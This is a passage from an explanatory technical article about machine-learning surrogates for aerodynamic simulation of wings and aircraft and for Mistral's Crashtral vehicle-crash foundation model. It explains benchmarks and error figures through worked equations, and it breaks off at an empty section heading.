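For a car at 140 km/h, or Mach 0.11, the increase in density is 0.6%, which a solver can ignore. At Mach 0.85 it is 40%, so the solver has to treat density as another unknown. For a steady flow, the condition $\nabla \cdot \vec{u} = 0$ then becomes $\nabla \cdot (\rho \vec{u}) = 0$. The solver also has to compute the temperature, which requires an equation for conservation of energy.

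Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing. On a plane flying at Mach 0.85, it exceeds the speed of sound there, although the plane itself does not. Engineers call this mixture of slower and faster flow transonic. Further back the air has to slow down again, and it usually does so abruptly, in a shock wave much thinner than a sheet of paper. If the shock stands at right angles to the flow, the pressure jumps by the factor

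$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} = 1 + \tfrac{7}{6}\,(M_1^2 - 1)$$

where $M_1$ is the Mach number just in front of the shock. At $M_1 = 1.3$ the pressure rises by 80%.

The position of the shock depends on the Mach number and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the oncoming air and the line from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. A larger angle makes the air above the wing move faster and, up to a point, increases lift. A small change in the Mach number or the angle can move the shock along the wing or strengthen it. Behind a strong shock, the slow air next to the wing's surface may be unable to flow against the higher pressure, so the flow separates from the surface. At a large enough angle, the flow separates from most of the top surface and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall.

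A pressure jump that moves is hard for a network to predict. Suppose the predicted shock is slightly too far back, so that the pressure is wrong by the whole jump $\Delta p$ on a strip covering a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the surface, and right everywhere else. The mean absolute error is $\varepsilon\,\Delta p$, and the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Delta p$. With a jump of 10,000 pascals and a strip covering 1% of the surface, these are 100 and 1,000 pascals. The mean absolute error is small even though the shock is in the wrong place. *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (Zafar, Abuhanieh and Yiğit, 2026) gives this as a reason not to trust a network on its average error alone.

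### The SHIFT-Wing test

SHIFT-Wing contains simulations of variants of NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner that aerodynamicists use as a shared test case, as car researchers use the DrivAer. The variants include only the fuselage and wing. Luminary Cloud varied seven features of the shape, including the wing's twist and sweep (how far the wing slants backwards). The version that Alkin and colleagues used has 1,698 RANS simulations at angles of attack from 0 to 4 degrees, with 1,138 at Mach 0.5 and 560 at Mach 0.85. Shocks appear only at Mach 0.85. Each result has about 3 million points on the surface and 6 million in the surrounding air.

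The points on the surface describe the aircraft's shape but not the direction of the wind, so the network needs the angle $\alpha$ as an extra input. Alkin and colleagues used a method from image generators, which changes the calculation in every transformer block:

$$h \leftarrow h + g(\alpha) \odot F\big( (1 + s(\alpha)) \odot \mathrm{norm}(h) + b(\alpha) \big)$$

Here $h$ is a token, $\mathrm{norm}$ brings its entries to a standard scale, $F$ is the block's attention layer or its small network, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Another small network computes the vectors $s$, $b$ and $g$ from the angle. The vectors $s$ and $b$ stretch and shift the input to $F$, and $g$ controls how much of the output the block adds to the token.

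The researchers trained one AB-UPT network for each Mach number, using 80% of the simulations. They needed higher numerical precision than for cars, so they halved the anchors to about 8,000 per branch to offset the extra computation. Training took 25 hours on one H100, and predicting all 9 million points of an aircraft takes about 25 seconds. The table gives mean absolute errors on the test aircraft.

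| Network | Surface pressure, Mach 0.5 (Pa) | Surface pressure, Mach 0.85 (Pa) | Wall friction, Mach 0.85 (Pa) | Air pressure, Mach 0.85 (Pa) | Air velocity, Mach 0.85 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoMINO | 207 | 743 | 1.62 | 745 | 9.49 |
| Transolver | 8.24 | 30.7 | 1.49 | 46.1 | 6.77 |
| Plain transformer | 5.78 | 19.3 | 1.46 | 29.8 | 4.40 |
| AB-UPT | 5.60 | 18.6 | 1.46 | 29.4 | 4.35 |
| AB-UPT, trained twice as long | 5.24 | 17.7 | 1.46 | 28.1 | 4.23 |

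With equal training, AB-UPT is only about 4% better than a plain transformer at predicting surface pressure at Mach 0.85. The relative error for wall friction is about 13%, compared with 5% for the SUVs. This error hardly differs between the three transformer designs, although their pressure errors differ a great deal, so something in the data, such as noise in the solver's friction values, probably limits all three.

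Alkin and colleagues also report a surface pressure error of 0.079% at Mach 0.85, again dividing by absolute pressure. The dynamic pressure at cruising altitude and that speed is about 12,060 pascals, so the average error is about 0.15% of dynamic pressure, compared with 1.2% for the SUVs. Air that follows a smooth wing is evidently easier to predict than the wake of a car, as long as the new aircraft resembles those in the training set.

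The anchors in this test also came from the solver's finished mesh, which is densest around the shocks and so reveals roughly where they are.

A network trained on both speeds together was no more accurate than two networks trained on one speed each. The combined network was trained for 400,000 steps, and its surface pressure errors at the two speeds were 5.70 and 18.89 pascals. The separate networks were trained for 200,000 steps each, and their errors were 5.60 and 18.64 pascals. Training on shock-free flights seems to do little to improve predictions for flights with shocks. Because the dataset has only two speeds, the test also can't show whether AB-UPT could predict how a shock changes as the plane accelerates.

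For drag and lift, Alkin and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 1.0, with the worst aircraft off by at most 2%. Lift varies so much between 0 and 4 degrees that even a mediocre model would have a high $R^2$, so the 2% figure is better evidence of accuracy. They also compared the predicted pressure with the solver's along slices of the wing close to the fuselage, halfway out and near the tip. Even in the worst prediction at Mach 0.85, two of the three slices matched well. Networks trained on 56 simulations instead of 448 had larger errors but still predicted lift accurately.

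### One aircraft from shape to forces

The reference version of the Common Research Model has a wing swept back by 35 degrees. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives dimensions that work out to a span of 58.8 metres and a wing area of 384 square metres. In this example, the aircraft flies at Mach 0.85 and an angle of attack of 2 degrees at 35,000 feet, where *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues, 2026) lists an air pressure of 23,840 pascals and a density of 0.380 kilograms per cubic metre. The pressures and forces below are made up but realistic.

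The network receives the surface points and the number 2, and returns a pressure for every point. Suppose that at a point on top of the wing, just in front of the shock, the pressure is 14,200 pascals. Aerodynamicists express this as a pressure coefficient, which measures the difference from the surrounding air in units of the dynamic pressure $q$:

$$C_p = \frac{p - p_\infty}{q} = \frac{14{,}200 - 23{,}840}{12{,}060} \approx -0.80$$

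A pressure this low means the air there is moving at about Mach 1.28. The formula for a shock at right angles to the flow gives a pressure behind the shock that is 1.74 times as high, or about 24,700 pascals. The pressure therefore rises by 10,500 pascals across the shock, about 600 times AB-UPT's average error.

This gives a rough check on how well the network places its shocks. Its relative L2 error on the surface was 0.221%, which is about 50 pascals. If misplaced shocks caused all of that error, the fraction of points on the wrong side of a shock would be

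$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{50}{10{,}500}\right)^2 \approx 0.00002$$

or about one in 40,000. On familiar aircraft, and with the solver's own mesh to guide it, AB-UPT puts the shock almost exactly where the solver does. In the surrounding air the L2 error is larger, at 0.651%, which is five times the L1 error. At Mach 0.5 it is less than three times, so at the higher speed a few regions, presumably around the shocks, have much larger errors than the rest.

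Adding up pressure and friction over the surface gives a force $F_x$ along the fuselage and a force $F_z$ at right angles to it. Drag and lift refer to the direction of the air, so the angle of attack enters once more:

$$F_{drag} = F_x \cos\alpha + F_z \sin\alpha, \qquad F_{lift} = F_z \cos\alpha - F_x \sin\alpha$$

With $F_x$ at 45,000 newtons and $F_z$ at 2.31 million, the lift is 2.31 million newtons, enough to carry 235 tonnes, and the drag is 126,000 newtons. Dividing each by the dynamic pressure and the wing area gives a lift coefficient of 0.50 and a drag coefficient of 0.027. Because drag is an eighteenth of lift, an error of 1,000 newtons is about 0.04% of the lift but almost 1% of the drag. A 2% error in drag, the worst that Alkin and colleagues found, would be about 2,500 newtons.

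### Thirty thousand wings

SHIFT-Wing's angles span only 4 degrees. *Going with the Speed of Sound* (Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much broader dataset, built at Emmi AI, but it covers only wings, without the rest of the aircraft. It contains about 30,000 RANS simulations run in OpenFOAM, each with a different combination of wing shape and flight condition. The wings vary in length, width at the root, sweep (from 0 to 40 degrees) and how much they narrow towards the tip. They are about the size of wind-tunnel models, with roots 0.7 to 1.2 metres wide. The air flows at 150 to 300 metres per second, or Mach 0.44 to 0.87, and meets the wing at angles from −10 to 10 degrees. Each mesh has about 3.3 million cells, few enough to make so many runs practical.

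It is hard to tell whether a simulation with shocks and separated flow has converged or failed, because a real flow can also jump or fluctuate. The researchers therefore used AB-UPT to help choose which simulations to inspect by hand. They checked those where its prediction differed unusually strongly from the solver's result and found several with poor meshes or impossible flow patterns. Removing these simulations was sensible, but it also removed cases on which the network scored badly.

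AB-UPT did best in a comparison with Transolver, a plain transformer, and PointNet, an older network without attention. All four models had between 7 and 8.3 million weights. On test wings within the training range, AB-UPT's relative L2 error was 0.53% for surface pressure, 4.2% for friction, 3.4% for velocity and 10.5% for vorticity. The pressure figure again appears to include the atmospheric background. If so, the error is about 540 pascals, or 1.8% of the dynamic pressure at a medium speed of 225 metres per second. The equivalent for SHIFT-Wing at Mach 0.85 is about 0.4%, so the wider range of conditions made the task harder.

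The network needs the speed and angle as inputs. Without them, the error in surface pressure rose from 0.5% to almost 11%. Adding the wing's sweep or length as an input made no difference, since the network can infer both from the points.

A designer would use such a network to find wings with little drag for the lift they produce. The best designs form a Pareto front, meaning that no other design has less drag and at least as much lift. AB-UPT reproduced this front for wings outside the training set. Its largest errors in drag and lift were for high-drag wings, which a designer would reject anyway.

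Paischer and colleagues then tested predictions well beyond the training range, with sweeps of up to 70 degrees and angles down to −30 degrees. $R^2$ was 0.911 for lift and 0.804 for drag, so the typical error in drag was 44% of its standard deviation. That is accurate enough to show a trend but not to choose between similar wings. The errors were largest at sweeps of 60 and 70 degrees and at angles of −26 degrees and below, and surprisingly stable elsewhere. Even the solver is unreliable at such angles, because the flow separates.

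### Flaps, engines and stall

An isolated wing has no fuselage or tail to disturb the air. The SHIFT-Wing dataset adds a fuselage but no engines. Neither dataset includes the flaps and slats that a plane extends from the rear and front edges of its wings to fly slowly. Landing combines these parts with high angles of attack and separated flow.

*HiLiftAeroML*, by researchers at NVIDIA, Boeing and Cadence, covers this situation. The team simulated the Common Research Model with engine housings, using 180 settings of the flaps and slats at ten angles of attack from 4 to 22 degrees. The plane flies at Mach 0.2, so shocks are no longer the main difficulty. The team used large-eddy simulation instead of RANS, with a model for the air next to the skin and meshes of 300 to 500 million cells. The simulated forces for a landing configuration agreed reasonably well with wind-tunnel measurements.

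Ashton and colleagues tested Transolver and NVIDIA's related GeoTransolver, but not AB-UPT. The table gives GeoTransolver's results. The errors are in pressure coefficients, which subtract the background atmospheric pressure that would otherwise make the errors look smaller.

| Training and test | Surface pressure error (%) | $R^2$ for lift |
|---|---|---|
| Random split over all angles | 4.5 | 0.99 |
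| Trained and tested at 12° | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| Trained and tested at 22° | 11.7 | 0.90 |
| Flaps and slats extended further than in training | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Higher angles than in training | 48.8 | −2.87 |
| Random split, only 35 training simulations | 42.4 | 0.54 |

Predictions were accurate for new flap settings, but at higher angles of attack the lift predictions were worse than using the average lift. In a separate test, both networks had errors of about 40% when predicting stalled flow that their training data did not cover. A network trained only on gentler flight would therefore be useless for finding the angle at which a new plane stalls.

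A network trained only on wings predicts the airflow over a landing aircraft poorly. In *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) trained the SMART network on Emmi AI's wings. Its average error was 3% on similar wings but 110% on the landing aircraft in HiLiftAeroML, which differed from the training data in speed and angles as well as shape. A network trained on six datasets of cars, wings and simple aircraft had an error of 90%, which fell to 33% after fine-tuning on eight simulations. Training from scratch on the same eight left an error of 63%. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with AB-UPT. Broad training therefore helps, but an error of 33% is still large.

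The models seem to transfer better when flight conditions stay similar. The Technical University of Munich reports that transformers trained on SuperWing, a set of 28,856 transonic wing simulations, did well on standard aircraft configurations without further training. A network's prediction can also serve as a solver's starting guess. Zafar and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace tried this on wings and complete wing-and-fuselage shapes. It cut the number of iterations to between a quarter and a half of the usual number, and the solver still applied its own convergence checks.

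Mistral has not added its own aircraft result to these. In October 2026 it announced that it would work with NVIDIA to develop public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models, with aerospace among the target industries. Neil Ashton, the lead author of *HiLiftAeroML*, is now Mistral's vice president of computational engineering.

### Flexible wings in a wind tunnel

All of these simulations treat the wing as rigid. A real wing bends upwards under load and its tip twists nose-down, which reduces the angle of attack there. Kulkarni and colleagues, at Luminary, cite measurements on a wind-tunnel model of the Common Research Model at Mach 0.85, where the tip rose by about 25 millimetres and twisted by about half a degree. That twist is an eighth of the range of angles of attack in SHIFT-Wing and is enough to move the shock.

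GeoTransolver, trained on a later version of SHIFT-Wing with about 2,300 simulations, matched the solver's drag and lift with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Its pressures were then compared with wind tunnel measurements from a physical model coated in pressure-sensitive paint. The predicted shock and point of lowest pressure differed visibly from the measurements. The differences grew towards the wingtip, where the twist is greatest, because the network had learned the behaviour of a wing that doesn't bend.

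To correct this, the researchers left GeoTransolver unchanged and trained a small additional network on 14 measured flight conditions. At angles not used in training, the corrected pressures differed from the measurements by 2.3–2.7% of the measured range. At Mach 0.85 and 3 degrees, $R^2$ was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for interpolating between neighbouring measurements. But all the measurements came from one aircraft shape at two speeds, so nobody knows whether the correction works for a different wing, which would bend differently.

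## How Crashtral predicts a vehicle crash

Each of the AB-UPT networks described so far was trained on one dataset of cars or wings and is accurate only on similar shapes. Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, is Mistral's attempt to build a network that engineers can reuse on different vehicles. The company announced it on 3 December 2026 as its first physics foundation model, a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Crashtral takes a vehicle's finite element mesh and predicts how the structure deforms in a head-on crash into a rigid wall.

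Mistral tested whether a single pre-trained network can generalise across vehicles and levels of simulation detail, and whether, like language models, it generalises better as the network and its training set grow. The company says its results support both hypotheses. They do if "generalise" means that the network needs less new data for a new vehicle, but its predictions for an unfamiliar vehicle are poor without any new data.

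### Why crashes are hard to predict

In a crash, metal buckles, folds, hits other metal and tears within a fraction of a second. Each of these events can change what happens elsewhere in the vehicle, as Dotson (2026) explains in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*.

Buckling is what happens to a ruler when someone presses its ends together. It stays straight up to a certain load and then suddenly bows sideways. For a flat strip whose ends can turn freely, that load is

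$$P_{cr} = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2}, \qquad I = \frac{b\,t^3}{12}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the material and $L$, $b$ and $t$ are the strip's length, width and thickness. Because the thickness is cubed, a strip that is 5% thinner buckles at a load 14% lower. If two beams share the load at the front of a car, such a difference can decide which of them folds first. The folded beam then carries much less, the other takes over, and the whole front crumples differently. Airflow usually changes only a little when the shape changes a little, although shock waves and separation are exceptions.

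Contact is just as abrupt. The engine exerts no force on the bulkhead behind it until the two touch, and a very large one a moment later. In *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model–Orchestrated Workflow*, Ito, Katagiri and Shiraishi give such jumps as one reason why crashes are harder for surrogates to predict than aerodynamics. A solver checks at every time step which surfaces touch, whereas a network has to learn this from its training examples. To help the network, some researchers add extra connections between parts that come into contact. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) tests this approach for cars that hit a pole sideways.

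When a weld breaks, the load it carried shifts to other parts of the body. The body's shape at 80 milliseconds also depends on what happened in the 80 milliseconds before, because steel that has bent too far doesn't spring back.

### The Armadillo architecture

Crashtral uses a new transformer design called Armadillo. Razzaq (2026) summarises the research paper in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*. The network takes the mesh, the list of parts and the connectors between them, the impact speed and a query time. For that time, it predicts the displacement of every node and the stress and plastic strain in every deformable shell element. Shell elements are flat and represent sheet metal. Plastic strain is the stretching that remains after the load is gone, so it shows where the metal has bent permanently and may be close to tearing.

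The stress is the von Mises stress, which combines the stresses in different directions into one number. For a thin sheet it is

$$\sigma_{vM} = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 - \sigma_x \sigma_y + \sigma_y^2 + 3\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the stresses along and across the sheet and $\tau$ is the shear. A pull of 300 megapascals one way and a squeeze of 100 the other way give about 361 megapascals. A steel that yields at 350 would start to deform permanently, although neither stress alone would be enough.

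AB-UPT takes a random sample of points and uses only their coordinates. This suits air, which is continuous. But a car body consists of separate sheets, and two points a millimetre apart may belong to different sheets that move together only if a weld joins them. Armadillo therefore follows the structure of the finite element model, from nodes and elements up to parts and the whole vehicle.

The first step divides each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements, with distance measured along the metal (the geodesic distance). This helps to keep the opposite walls of a hollow beam in separate patches, because they can fold in opposite directions even though they may be only 6 centimetres apart through the air.

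Each patch becomes one token. A million elements need at least 7,800 patches but in practice take about 10,000, presumably because small parts leave many patches partly empty. Self-attention among 10,000 tokens takes 100 million comparisons per layer, compared with a trillion if each element were its own token. Every patch can exchange information with every other, so the bumper can directly influence the prediction for the rear doors.

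Two more kinds of token carry information about how the patches are grouped and connected. Each part has a token, and the part tokens exchange information through attention. Each spot weld, bolt, joint or line of adhesive also has a token, which exchanges information through cross-attention with the patches that the connection holds together. Razzaq lists no network component specifically for contact, so the network probably has to learn from examples which parts will collide.

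The decoder then works from coarse to fine. In simplified notation, the predicted displacement of node $i$ at time $t$ is a sum of three terms:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_i(t) = \mathbf{u}_i^{part}(t) + \mathbf{u}_i^{patch}(t) + \mathbf{r}_i(t)$$

The first term moves the whole part as if it were rigid:

$$\mathbf{u}_i^{part} = (R - 1)(\mathbf{X}_i - \mathbf{c}) + \mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}_i$ is the node's original position, $\mathbf{c}$ the centre of the part, $R$ a rotation and $\mathbf{d}$ a shift. The second term moves and turns each patch separately. It can also curve the patch, using components that grow with the square of the distance from the patch's centre. The third term is a small correction for each node.

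Suppose a node in the front of the floor moves 376.5 mm. This might be the sum of 400 mm from the part's motion, −25 mm from the patch's motion and 1.5 mm from the correction. Much of a car behind the crumple zone moves almost as one piece, so the part's motion describes it well, and the other two terms can describe the folds.

### Any moment in one forward pass

An ordinary crash solver has to advance in tiny steps. In one step, a sound wave in the metal must not travel further than the length of the smallest element. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so for elements of 5 mm the limit is

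$$\Delta t \leq \frac{0.005\ \text{m}}{5{,}000\ \text{m/s}} = 0.000001\ \text{s}$$

or one microsecond. A crash that lasts 100 milliseconds needs 100,000 such steps.

An engineer who wants to know the shape of the car after 60 milliseconds enters that number as Crashtral's query time and gets the answer in one forward pass. The prediction for 60 milliseconds doesn't use the one for 55, so errors can't build up from step to step. Predictions for different moments can also run in parallel on several GPUs.

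The drawback is that nothing in this set-up forces successive predictions to fit together. Each could be slightly off in a different direction, and the car would appear to tremble. This matters most for deceleration, which engineers can calculate from three displacements in a row:

$$a(t) \approx \frac{u(t + \Delta t) - 2u(t) + u(t - \Delta t)}{\Delta t^2}$$

If the three displacements have independent errors of typically 1 mm and the interval is 5 milliseconds, the error in the deceleration is typically

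$$\frac{\sqrt{6} \times 0.001\ \text{m}}{(0.005\ \text{s})^2} \approx 98\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or 10 g, ten times the acceleration of gravity. An error of a millimetre in position is harmless, but 10 g is a large part of what the occupants experience.

Networks that step forward in time have trouble with deceleration too, as the footwell predictions in *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* showed. *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (2026) had better results. It compares stepping forward in time, predicting the whole crash at once and using time as an input, and reports accurate positions, velocities and accelerations with GeoTransolver, the NVIDIA network that other researchers tested on aircraft.

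### The simulated crashes

Earlier crash surrogates learned from far fewer examples. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* used 150 simulations of a bare car body. Mistral's dataset contains 55,049 simulations of complete vehicles, which took about 12 million processor-core hours to run (Qué!, *Mistral entrena 'Crashtral' con 55.049 choques virtuales*, 2026). According to Faisal's *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (2026), it is the largest crash dataset reported.

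The simulations cover ten vehicles, using public finite element models from the US road safety agency NHTSA and from CCSA, an American collision research centre. Mistral's researchers simulated the crashes with OpenRadioss, an open-source solver. For pre-training, they used 39,824 simulations of eight of the vehicles, about 5,000 per vehicle, with meshes of 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes. They left the other two vehicles out of pre-training.

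Every simulated vehicle hits a rigid wall with its full width at 56.3 km/h (35 mph), the speed NHTSA uses for its frontal crash ratings. Using only one type of crash made the problem easier, but it also limits what the network can learn. Impact speed is one of the inputs, but it was the same in every training example, so the network could not learn how a different speed changes the result. At 64 km/h, a vehicle has 29% more energy to absorb, and parts that survive at 56.3 km/h may fold. The network also could not learn what happens when only half of the front hits the obstacle or when the obstacle gives way.

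The number of vehicles also matters more than the number of simulations for predicting how a new vehicle will crash. The forty thousand simulated crashes involve only eight basic structures.

### Accuracy on a familiar pickup

The researchers first compared Armadillo with seven other designs on a single vehicle, which they call Pickup 1. The strongest competitor was SMART, the network that Hagnberger and Niepert developed for aerodynamics. Razzaq gives the errors in displacement for three sizes of network:

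| Size | Weights in Crashtral | Armadillo's error (mm) | SMART's error (mm) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 29 million | 7.80 | 9.22 | −15% |
| M | 358 million | 7.33 | 8.81 | −17% |
| L | 1.5 billion | 7.11 | 8.48 | −16% |

Even the smallest Armadillo network beats the largest SMART network, so design mattered more than size on this test. Armadillo also took less computation to train.

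The gap is wider for bending. Armadillo's error was 0.71 degrees, compared with 2.83 degrees for SMART. A network can put every node nearly in the right place and still get the angles wrong. If two nodes are 5 mm apart and one of them sits 0.25 mm too high, the metal between them tilts by

$$\arctan\left(\frac{0.25}{5}\right) \approx 2.9^\circ$$

which is about the size of SMART's error. Armadillo's decoder moves whole patches smoothly before it corrects single nodes, and that probably helps to keep neighbouring nodes in line. Folds absorb much of the energy in a crash, so their shape is important.

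CrashSolver, a network made specifically for crashes, predicted bending more accurately, with an error of 0.92 degrees. *CarCrashNet* (2026) presents the network along with a public set of crash simulations. CrashSolver also groups the vehicle's structure into a hierarchy. It did best overall in CarCrashNet's own tests, but its lead varied by vehicle. On 25 test crashes of a Dodge Neon, its root-mean-square error was 32.8 mm, compared with 33.9 mm for Transolver and 34.4 mm for GeoTransolver. The leading designs performed similarly on a Toyota Yaris. CrashSolver's lead was largest on a Chevrolet Silverado, a pickup with a more complicated structure, which is consistent with Armadillo's success with a similar approach.

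CrashSolver's 32.8 mm error and Armadillo's 7.11 mm error aren't directly comparable because they come from different vehicles and training sets. The choice of error measure can also make a large difference. On the same Neon crashes that gave the 32.8 mm figure, CrashSolver's mean absolute error was 18.0 mm.

CarCrashNet's results are useful for judging what a given number of millimetres means. CrashSolver's error on the Neon was 8.8% of the displacement, so the typical displacement was

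$$\frac{32.8\ \text{mm}}{0.088} \approx 370\ \text{mm}$$

If nodes in Mistral's pickup move about as far, an error of 7.11 mm is roughly 2% of that distance. In the CarCrashNet results, CrashSolver's error varied over the crash, and it was 50.9 mm in the last frame, when the metal had deformed the most. An engineer who mainly cares about the final shape should therefore check the error at the end of the crash as well as the average.

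### What the errors mean for the occupants

Carmakers judge a crash mainly by its effect on the people inside, which depends largely on how quickly the cabin slows down. A common measure of this is the occupant load criterion (OLC). It is defined for an ideal occupant who at first moves freely, because the belt has some slack and the airbag needs time to inflate. Once this occupant has moved 65 mm forward relative to the car, the belt and airbag slow them at a constant rate over another 235 mm, until they are moving at the same speed as the car. The OLC is that constant deceleration, so a lower value is better.

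Let $v_0$ be the impact speed and $v(t)$ the speed of the cabin. The free movement ends at the time $t_1$ for which

$$\int_0^{t_1} \big(v_0 - v(t)\big)\,dt = 0.065\ \text{m}$$

The OLC is then the deceleration $a$ that satisfies both of these conditions, where $t_2$ is the moment at which the occupant and the car have the same speed:

$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2} \big(v_0 - a\,(t - t_1) - v(t)\big)\,dt = 0.235\ \text{m}, \qquad v_0 - a\,(t_2 - t_1) = v(t_2)$$

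Take a car that hits the wall at 56.3 km/h, or 15.64 metres per second, and slows at a steady 20 g without bouncing back. It stops after 80 milliseconds and 0.62 metres. The free movement ends after 26 milliseconds, when the occupant has travelled 0.40 metres over the ground. In total the occupant can travel 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.92 metres, which leaves 0.52 metres for stopping:

$$a = \frac{v_0^2}{2 \times 0.52\ \text{m}} \approx 235\ \text{m/s}^2 \approx 24\ g$$

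The occupant slows down harder than the car because they move forward 65 mm inside it before the belt tightens. A car that slows sharply at the start protects the occupant better because the belt tightens sooner.

The Mistral team compared predictions with the solver's results for 873 pickup crashes. Schock (2026), in *Mistral Crashtral*, lists the average errors:

| Measure | Crashtral (%) | SMART (%) |
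|---|---|---|
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Peak deceleration (5 ms) | 5.65 | 7.37 |
| Change in velocity | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The last row is the least informative because the total change in velocity hardly varies between crashes. Every vehicle starts at 56.3 km/h and ends up rolling slowly backwards. Peak deceleration is the hardest of the three to predict because it depends on a short moment, and small errors in displacement can distort it greatly. So an error of 5.65% is a good result. If the errors in position were independent from one moment to the next, even a typical error of 1 mm would have put the deceleration off by about 10 g. Crashtral's errors in the cabin must therefore be very small or change slowly over time.

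The OLC depends on distances, which smooth out brief errors. At an OLC of 24 g, an error of 0.70% is less than 0.2 g. A different test, on 128 crashes that the network had not trained on, gave a larger average error of 0.56 g, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. That $R^2$ means the typical error is about a fifth of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the OLC in these crashes must have been at least

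$$\frac{0.56\ g}{\sqrt{1 - 0.96}} = 2.8\ g$$

The crashes were therefore quite varied. With an error of this size, engineers can use the model to separate good designs from bad ones, but not to choose between two whose OLCs differ by a few tenths of a g.

### One generalist against eight specialists

Good results on one pickup don't require a foundation model. Luminary Cloud had already presented SHIFT-Crash, a surrogate for a whole vehicle, at an engineering congress in Detroit in April 2026, as Internet Info Agency's *Luminary Unveils SHIFT-Crash* (2026) reports. It learned from 5,000 simulations of a 2010 Toyota Yaris and predicts deformation and stress in seconds for variants of that car. DEVELOP3D repeats Luminary's claim that the model retains its knowledge of crash physics from one vehicle programme to the next, but training on a single car is weak support for that claim.

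Mistral's pre-training set has about as many simulations per vehicle as SHIFT-Crash has for its Yaris. The researchers could therefore compare eight networks, each trained on one vehicle, with one network trained on all eight, using the same amount of computation for each approach. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* that the single network with 1.5 billion weights did better than the eight specialists.

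This is the most important result for the idea of a foundation model. When the network predicts a crash of one vehicle, about seven-eighths of what it learned came from other vehicles, which evidently helped. Crumple zones in different cars fold in similar ways, so examples from one car can be useful for another. However, the test cars were variants of the eight vehicles in the training set.

Razzaq notes that the advantage depends on scale. A small network may not have enough weights to learn eight structures as well as a specialist network learns one. Something similar may have happened in aerodynamics, where AB-UPT's training became unstable when researchers included both full-size cars and small-scale models.

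Mistral also reports that accuracy keeps improving with more data and more weights. In language models, such improvements often follow a power law,

$$E = c\,N^{-b}$$

where $E$ is the error, $N$ the number of weights or training examples, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. The results for Pickup 1 give an idea of $b$ for the number of weights. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of weights grew 52-fold and the error fell from 7.80 to 7.11 mm:

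$$b = \frac{\ln(7.80/7.11)}{\ln 52} \approx 0.023$$

With this exponent, doubling the size of the network reduces the error by only 1.6%. Enlarging the network alone will therefore not reduce the error on a single vehicle much, and the smallest network is almost as good as the largest. Larger networks should be more useful when there are more vehicles to learn. The value of $b$ comes from just three networks trained on one pickup, so it doesn't apply to the pre-training on eight vehicles.

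### New vehicles and finer meshes

A carmaker will want to use the network on a vehicle that isn't among the eight. The researchers tested this on a pickup that wasn't in the pre-training data. The network was applied zero-shot, meaning without further training, and its error was 106.2 mm, or almost 30% if the typical displacement was again around 370 mm. The prediction may show roughly how far the pickup crumples, but an engineer couldn't use it to compare two designs.

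After fine-tuning on 100 simulations of the new pickup, the error was 16.9 mm, or about 5% by the same estimate. That is more than twice the error on Pickup 1, but the predictions are much more useful than before fine-tuning. The improvement doesn't by itself show that the pre-training was worthwhile, because a new network would also learn something from 100 simulations.

To reach a target accuracy on an unfamiliar truck, Crashtral, which was pre-trained on eight vehicles, needed 44 new simulations, while the best model pre-trained on a single vehicle needed 108. This is more encouraging than Nerrise and colleagues' aerodynamics results, where pre-training on one car shape barely helped with others. Crashtral's pre-training data were more varied, and the speed, solver and type of crash apparently stayed the same for the new truck, whereas several such conditions changed at once in the aerodynamics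 test.

The largest saving came with finer meshes. Industrial meshes have over 20 million nodes, about ten times as many as those in the pre-training set. Fine meshes matter in crash simulation because a fold needs several elements to form properly. With large elements, the simulated metal can't bend tightly enough.

They also take far more computation. With ten times as many elements in a sheet, each element's edges are shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The time step has to shrink by the same factor, so the solver does about 32 times as much work:

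$$10 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 32$$

Faisal reports that Crashtral, fine-tuned on meshes ten times finer than those in pre-training, reached a relative error of about 3% with one-eighteenth as many simulations as a network trained from scratch needed. If the ratio holds for its vehicles, a carmaker that would otherwise need 180 detailed simulations could use 10. The reduction is much greater than in the GP-UPT experiment, where pre-training on simpler airflow simulations replaced about half of the detailed ones. A coarse mesh and a fine one represent the same vehicle and crash, so the network has less to relearn than it does for a new vehicle.

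All of these tests used structures made by conventional carmakers. O'Shei expects the real test to be unusual crumple zones and new composite materials. Composites often splinter where steel would fold, so training on steel bodies may help little. A large carmaker could widen the model's range by training it on its own archive of simulations. BMW Group, which also works with Mistral on crash simulation, runs thousands of virtual crashes a week.

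The limits are greater outside the car industry. In May, Mistral wrote that the same class of model can serve many industries if it is retrained or fine-tuned. Dotson reports that Johannes Brandstetter, now Mistral's vice president of AI for engineering, was more cautious about a single model in December, saying that one that works well for collisions may not suit aircraft or semiconductors. The two statements are compatible because a new industry could use the same kind of network with different weights. But it would then need its own training data, and much of a foundation model's value comes from avoiding that need.

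### How long a prediction takes

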